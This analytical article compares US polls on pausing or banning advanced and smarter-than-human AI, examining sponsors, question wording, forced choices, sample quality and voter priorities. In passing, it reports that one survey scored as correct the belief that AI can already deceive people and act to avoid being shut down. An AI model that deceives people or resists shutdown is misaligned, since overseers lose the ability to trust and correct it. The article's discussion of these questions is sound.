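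Forecasters' dates for general AI depend heavily on how it is defined. The Institute noted that in December 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected "weakly general" AI in March 2026 but AGI, under a stricter definition, in August 2032.

The form of a forecasting question also affects the answers. When Pauketat and colleagues asked in 2021 whether sentient AI was possible, respondents split between "yes", "no" and "not sure". But when asked for the probability of sentient AI within 100 years, most called it likely. When asked how many years it would take, most of those who didn't rule it out said 20 or fewer. Questions that assume the technology will arrive seem to make people more confident that it will.

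It is unclear whether defining AGI would raise or lower the 63% figure. Respondents who pictured a well-informed chatbot might support a ban more strongly if they learned that the statement meant a machine that could outthink any scientist, but others might support it less if they learned that the same machine could look for cures for diseases.

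## How other polls on pausing and banning AI compare

Other polls have found that between 21% and 82% of Americans favor holding back more powerful AI. Much of that range comes from the type of question. Some pollsters ask whether people support or oppose a single policy, as the AIMS survey in effect did with its statement on smarter-than-human AI. Others ask under what conditions anyone should build a technology, or make respondents choose between two policies.

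### Who ran the polls

Two of the organisations that have polled most directly on bans also take sides on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 open letter, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 and published the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). It also organised a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The statement and the poll came out together, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (The Future of Life Institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.)

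The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which describes the institute's work as independent. But the institute's press release on an earlier poll, *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), quotes an official of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who refers to "our polling" and calls for AI legislation.

Each organisation's results fit its position. The Future of Life Institute found a majority against building superhuman AI under current conditions, and the AI Policy Institute found that voters prefer guardrails to a ban. Neither would have needed to tamper with anything to get these results, because a poll's sponsor decides which policies respondents can choose.

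The other pollsters have less at stake. Common Dreams reported that Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, tested support for a bill from two progressive members of Congress. Rethink Priorities is a research organisation that studies AI risk among other subjects, and YouGov is a commercial pollster. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported one by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

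| Sponsor | Dates | US sample | Question and answer options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | Adults | Support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% support |
| Rethink Priorities | 2023 | Adults | Support or oppose a pause on AI research, after messages from both sides | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | How to develop superhuman AI: one choice, from "never" to "as quickly as possible" | 30% never, 34% only once shown to be safe and controllable, 5% as quickly as possible |
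| Future of Life Institute | Same survey | Same sample | Support, oppose or neither: an immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | 64% support |
| Fox News | December 2025 | Registered voters | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| AI Policy Institute | 10 to 11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Agree or disagree: no smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they can control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
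| AI Policy Institute | Same survey | Same sample | Mandatory guardrails, or a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% guardrails, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute | Same survey | Same sample | The same temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Data for Progress | September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
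| AP-NORC | 24 to 28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, 25% right pace |

The AP-NORC sample is the best of these because NORC recruits its panel randomly from the population. The AI Policy Institute, like AIMS, used opt-in panels, and its stated margin of error of 4.2 points implies an effective sample size of only about 540. The 2023 AIMS supplement had a similar number of respondents but twice the effective sample size. The Future of Life Institute's margin of 2.2 points is what 2,000 equally weighted respondents would give, so the institute apparently didn't adjust it for weighting.

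### Support-or-oppose questions

In April 2023, 69% of Americans told YouGov they supported a six-month pause. Two and a half years later, 64% told the Future of Life Institute they supported an immediate pause with no fixed end. In September 2026, 68% told Data for Progress they supported a permanent ban on superintelligence together with a pause on other advanced AI.

Support hardly changed as the proposals became far more drastic. Public opinion may have hardened at the same rate, but it seems more likely that many people are answering a simpler question, whether someone should slow AI development down. Rethink Priorities' 51% is the exception, but about a quarter of its respondents neither supported nor opposed the pause.

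The bill in the Data for Progress poll combines the permanent ban with a pause that would last until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A person who liked only one of these measures could still have supported the bill. Its sponsors had announced it days before the poll, yet only 7% of respondents took no side, so most must have been reacting to the pollster's description, which Common Dreams did not reproduce.

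The Future of Life Institute's survey shows that people can give conflicting answers to questions like these. It asked about several approaches to AI development separately. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but the most popular approach was slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. When the whole sample had to pick a single position, only 5% wanted companies to develop superhuman AI as quickly as possible.

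### Questions with a condition

The Future of Life Institute's best-known result, that 64% think nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever, combines support for two very different policies. Transformer reported that 30% chose "never" and 34% chose development only after confirmation that the technology can be controlled and made safe. Support for an immediate pause was also 64%, but this is a coincidence.

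Unlike AIMS, this survey defined the technology it asked about. It described superhuman AI as AI that would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", with examples such as inventing new technologies and designing better AI systems. Respondents then rated possible benefits and risks. About two thirds thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop it, and a similar share thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to. Unlike in most polls on AI, respondents had therefore given some thought to both sides before answering the later questions.

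The "never" share is the closest match to the AIMS statement on smarter-than-human AI, which proposed a ban with no end date. It was 30%, while an estimated 54% of all AIMS respondents agreed with the ban. If the two samples had held the same views, at least 24 of those 54 percentage points, or nearly half of the ban's supporters, would have come from people who would have picked something short of "never" if given more options. The surveys were two years apart and described the technology differently, so the exact share means little, but it is plausible that some people agreed with the ban because AIMS lacked an option closer to their view. Respondents who wanted to hold back such AI until it was safe could not say so, and agreeing with a ban was probably closer to that view than disagreeing.

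The AI Policy Institute's 82% comes from a statement that is much easier to agree with, that companies should hold off on building smarter-than-human AI "until they can demonstrate they can control them". Hardly anyone would argue for building machines that nobody can control, and the statement mentions no drawback to waiting. It also doesn't specify what would count as a demonstration or who would judge it, so even the head of an AI company could sincerely agree. Question order may also have raised the figure, because the statement just before it asserted a "serious risk of losing control" of AI, according to the questionnaire in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). The agree-disagree format could have raised it too, through acquiescence bias, as it could in AIMS.

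The Future of Life Institute's poll suggests that better-informed people are more inclined to hold AI back. Among respondents who scored high on its test of what AI can do, 72% chose "never" or "not until safe", compared with 49% of low scorers. But the Institute counted it as correct to believe that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so high scorers were partly people who already believed alarming things about AI. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, however, were more open to unrestricted development.

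### Forced choices

Support for a ban was lowest in the AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until research had proved them safe. The guardrails option meant mandatory safety and security measures for the most advanced models. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. They also preferred guardrails to no regulation, by 78% to 8%.

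If the same people answered every pairing, as the questionnaire indicates, these totals imply that at most 21% preferred the ban to both alternatives and at least 42% (63 minus 21) chose it over no regulation but not over guardrails. At least 29% (66 plus 63 minus 100) must have consistently ranked guardrails first, the ban second and no regulation last. The true share could be as high as 63%, and the Institute could calculate it from the individual answers.

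Democrats and Republicans differed more on this ban than the Institute's report suggests. Its figures show that 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban over no regulation, a gap of 17 points, though the report gives the survey's widest partisan gap as 11 points, on export controls. Republicans supported guardrails about as much as Democrats did, so the parties mostly disagree about what to do if guardrails are not available.

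### A second choice, or a steered answer?

The Institute interprets support for the ban as mainly a refusal to leave AI unregulated. If so, many people would prefer something milder but accept a ban when it is the only alternative offered. That would explain most of the differences between the polls. The AIMS 63% comes from a support-or-oppose question, so it would include both people who most want a ban and people who would settle for one. Polls that offer a choice between a ban and guardrails separate the two groups.

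Alternatively, there is a good case that the wording of the options steered respondents. The "no regulation" option made users, and not companies, responsible for all illegal activity. Few people hold that position, so almost any policy would have beaten it. The guardrails option required models to include protections against helping to create bioweapons and against evading human control. It offered the safety that a ban is supposed to provide, without mentioning that the protections might fail. The AI Policy Institute says that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". Several of its other questions did, but none of the three pairings of guardrails, the ban and no regulation included an argument against any option.

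The survey's questions on local data centers partly test whether an attractively worded alternative is enough to make support for any ban collapse. Support for banning the data centers was 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when it was data centers with guardrails. That is a drop of 19 points, compared with 42 for the ban on more powerful AI, even though the regulated option for data centers was if anything more generous, adding transparency rules and job protections such as worker retraining. People evidently can still prefer a ban to an attractive compromise when they strongly want something stopped, at least when it would be built near them.

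Other pollsters' results also favor the second-choice reading. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The Fox News poll is less informative because neither of its options was a ban.

The second-choice reading is therefore probably right about the order of people's preferences, but the 66% to 21% margin doesn't reliably measure how strongly they prefer guardrails. A fairer poll would state the main objection to a ban, that it might hand the lead to China, and the main objection to guardrails, that nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of a very capable system. It would also offer all three options at once.

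Guardrails and a conditional ban are also more alike than their names suggest. At least 48% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents must have both preferred guardrails to a ban and agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI before they can show control. These answers are compatible because a ban on everything more powerful than today's systems would stop the next ordinary product release, whereas the statement about control concerned only AI smarter than humans. Some respondents may also have taken "guardrails" to mean that a company could not proceed until it had met the safety requirements, which would amount to an indefinite ban on a dangerous enough system.

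### Has opinion hardened since 2023?

None of these pollsters has repeated the AIMS statement on smarter-than-human AI, but the question about pace allows a rough comparison over time. Excluding people who were not sure or gave no answer, 60% of adults in the 2023 AIMS supplement and 66% in AP-NORC's September 2026 poll said AI was developing too quickly. The gap is wider among all respondents, at 49% and 64%, because about 19% of AIMS respondents were not sure, while only about 3% of AP-NORC's gave no answer on the scale.

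So the rise may be only about six points, and the surveys also differ in sample and wording. AP-NORC mainly confirms, with a random sample, that unease about the pace of AI is not limited to people who join opt-in panels. Labow also reports a wide partisan gap, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying AI is moving too quickly.

### Sentient AI

None of the polls above measured support for a ban on sentient AI. The nearest comparison is *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), in which Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public about AI systems with subjective experience, a concept close to sentience in AIMS. Both groups were divided over whether anyone should create such systems. Most respondents in both groups agreed that AI developers should put safeguards in place now against the risks.

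Opinion on creating sentient AI thus looks less one-sided than in AIMS, where between 58% and 70% of those with an opinion supported a ban. The difference could come from the questions, since AIMS respondents judged a proposed ban and were not offered safeguards as an alternative. The pattern is similar to the one for smarter-than-human AI, in that more people support precautions than a ban.

### How much voters care

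Few Americans name AI as their main political concern. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026), conducted from 8 to 11 June, asked people to name the most important political issue in their own words. The economy came first with 32%. AI was not among the eleven categories reported, although climate was, with 1%. "Other" answers made up 6%, so at most about 6% of voters named AI, unless the pollster counted some mentions of it under a heading such as the economy.

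AI had apparently not overtaken voters' usual concerns by the midterm elections. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports an election-day poll in which about four in ten voters chose the economy as the top issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, leaving roughly three in ten for all other issues.

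People can hold sincere views on AI and still rank it low, but a politician risks little by ignoring a 63% majority on a subject that few voters put first. People who have not thought much about a subject also tend to be easier to persuade, so a real campaign for or against a ban could change the figures a lot. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, though, 74% of voters thought that AI would become a more important political issue, and 15% thought it would become less important.
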